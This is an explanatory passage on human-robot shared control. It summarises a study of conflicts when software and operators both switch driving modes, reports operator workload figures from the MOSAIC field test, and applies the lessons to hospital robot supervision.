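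With the real robot, people who could switch between steering and autonomous driving were about 10 per cent faster than when they steered throughout. Letting the software switch as well brought no significant gain over either arrangement. Chiou and colleagues think the main reason was a conflict for control. When someone drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, the software detected a lack of progress and switched to autonomous driving, and the person then switched back. Runs averaged 15 switches, compared with 9 when only the person could switch. Runs in which the software switched more often also took longer, though it may have switched more often for people who were already struggling.

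The groups were small and consisted mostly of young men, and the building was empty during the trials with the real robot. The conflict would be more dangerous near pedestrians. If a hospital supervisor backs a robot away from a patient and then pauses to look around, software that measures only progress might drive it forward again. The hospital should let the software stop the robot at any time but resume autonomous driving only after the supervisor hands back control. If the supervisor leaves a robot standing under manual control while busy with another, the software can send a reminder.

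Even well-chosen switches take up the supervisor's time. The lunar field test in *MOSAIC* gave one operator three levels of control. At the highest level, the robots chose their own objectives. At the middle level, the operator could redirect a single robot, for instance by sending it to a particular spot. At the lowest level, the operator steered directly. Water damage kept one of the five planned robots out of the final 40-minute mission in a Swiss quarry.

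The operator was busy for 78.2 per cent of the mission, despite an autonomy ratio of 86 per cent. Steering took 31.4 per cent of the time, monitoring 27.3 per cent and troubleshooting 19.5 per cent. The four remaining robots needed manual driving for 0.1, 4.3, 12.4 and 17.0 per cent of the mission. The average is only 8.45 per cent, but one person had to drive all four, and the shares add up to about a third of the mission.

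The damaged robot also added to the operator's work after it left the team. It was the only robot that could detect rocks automatically, so the operator had to mark the targets by hand. A hospital could have the same problem if the only robot that reports blocked corridors to the others broke down.

The MOSAIC team recommends an automatically managed task queue, like the one Baemin introduced, and a second person who only steers. It aims for two or three operators for about ten robots. At the hospital, a dedicated driver would make sense in the weeks after an expansion or a major update, when the robots need the most steering. When they need less, that person can go back to sharing the calls with the supervisor.
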